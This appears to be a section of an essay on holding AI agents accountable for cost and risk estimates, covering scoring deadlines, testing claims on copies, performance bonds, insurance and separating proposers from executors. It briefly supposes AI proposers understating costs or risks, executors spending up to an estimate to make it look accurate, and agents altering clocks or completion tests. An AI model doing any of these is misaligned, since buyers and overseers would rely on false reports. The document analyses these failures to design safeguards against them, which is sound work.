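The buyer can score and enforce a promised completion date, as California does. The buyer deducts a set amount from a bid's score for each day the bidder says the work will take, then charges the operator the same amount for each day the work is late. This works only if the operator can pay and the agent cannot alter the clock or the test for completion.

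Promises of low risk are hard to enforce against a contractor, but a buyer can test an AI system's promise by repeating its work. Suppose a proposer claims a 1 percent chance of losing data and the true chance is 5 percent. If the buyer runs the plan on 200 test copies and rejects it after more than five failures, it will catch the false claim about 94 percent of the time. If the claim were true, the buyer would reject the plan less than 2 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the runs fail independently and that the copies resemble the real system, including its neglected parts.

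Fradkin and Krishnan also penalized overconfidence in their auction. A model that failed after claiming a 95 percent chance of success lost about a third more than one that had claimed 60 percent. But the penalty was in internal credits, which can influence a model only if its instructions or training make it try to keep them. Fradkin and Krishnan also suggest asking proposers for a list of budgets, with the chance of success at each, instead of a single price. A proposer might claim a 40 percent chance of success on a budget of 20 and 80 percent on a budget of 60, and the buyer could test both claims before choosing.

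### Bonds and insurance bind companies

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes payment rules for AI agents that resemble a performance bond. A third party holds the agent's fee until somebody has checked the work. If the agent needs to handle the client's money, an underwriter can cover losses for a premium and require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 of a client's money for a fee of $2. The client pays a premium of 20 cents, and the provider puts up $1 in collateral. The researchers tested the rules only in simulation.

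A bond against underestimates would have to make the operator pay whatever a job cost above the claim. The operator would then have a reason to choose or train a proposer that doesn't claim a job will cost 5 when it will cost 200. The bond would affect the model's behavior only through that decision. A rich developer might still accept the losses to win customers, as Boeing did to win the MQ-25.

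Existing insurance was not designed to cover underestimated bids. The general liability policies that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes might pay if an AI agent built into a product injured someone or damaged property, but a plan that costs ten times its estimate causes neither injury nor property damage. Trout and colleagues report that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not price the risk, and that insurers have begun to exclude it.

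A surety would also struggle to set the fee. Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such, because the same model can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another. An insurer needs the agent to have a defined role and limited permissions, and it needs records of comparable work.

Shared models make the risk harder to spread. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing 10. If the failures are independent, its total losses will usually be close to 100. If all the customers use the same model and a faulty update would make them all fail at once, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000.

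### Separating the proposer from the executor

Separating the proposer from the executor, as in Drexler's open agency, removes the motive to buy in, but the proposer also loses nothing when its estimate is wrong. A can claim 20, collect its reward when somebody approves the plan, and leave the executor or the buyer to cover the other 180. Sponsors of railways and weapons are in a similar position, since they argue for projects that other people build.

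The buyer can restore some of the proposer's responsibility for its estimate by holding back part of its reward until the job is finished and reducing it for any error in the estimate. The proposer may then blame the executor. With AI systems, the buyer can sometimes settle this by having another executor follow the same plan on a test copy. If the second run costs about as much as the first, the estimate was probably at fault. An executor that knows the estimate could also spend up to it, making a high estimate look accurate.

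Alternatively, the buyer can ask executors to quote a binding price for the plan before approving it. If none will do the work for less than 180, the buyer can reject the proposer's estimate of 20 before spending anything on the plan. The executors could still underbid, but their operators would be liable for the difference. Separating the proposer from the executor does little if one company supplies both systems and profits from the whole sale.

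Agora separates planning from execution, while SALE lets each proposer carry out its own plan. On MMLU-Pro, having a model divide up the problem raised Agora's score by 1.9 percentage points, and auctioning the parts added another 1.9 points. Planning and execution can therefore work well when separated. Neither experiment tested whether separation makes estimates more honest, because no proposer stood to gain from a low estimate.

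### When the approver wants a cheap plan

A person who wants a cheap plan approved can defeat any of these remedies. With AI, they can easily keep asking for estimates until they get a low one. An approver who requests 20 independent estimates from one system and keeps the lowest will tend to choose an underestimate, so the winner's curse can occur even with a single bidder.

| Remedy | How an approver can defeat it | Evidence with AI systems |
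|---|---|---|
| Correcting claims from records | Treat a new model version as having no record | Agora tested it on stated confidence, without bidders trying to beat it |
| Making an independent estimate | Request several and keep the lowest | TokenCast tested forecasts of token use |
| Rejecting outliers | Accept any explanation for a low bid | Mostly argument, though studies show that models share errors |
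| Fixing the budget | Extend it when the money runs out | Argument |
| Approving in stages | Approve each stage without checking it | Xu and colleagues tested selective review on recorded runs, with estimated losses |
| Scoring promises | Give risk little weight or waive the penalty | SALE tested scores for plans but did not enforce promises |
| Requiring a bond | Decline the cover and accept the risk | Hua and colleagues tested similar rules in simulation |
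| Separating proposer and executor | Buy both from one company | Argument |

Hua and colleagues include this kind of exception in their rules. If the client declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the work can still go ahead once a human signs a statement accepting the full risk. That is reasonable for people spending their own money, but an official who signs for a hospital accepts a risk that patients and taxpayers will bear.

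The buyer can make these tactics harder by keeping every plan the approver requested, including the rejected ones. It can also put someone who gains nothing from approving the plan in charge of the records, budget extensions and exceptions, much as Gray wanted outsiders to audit the costs in British defense plans.
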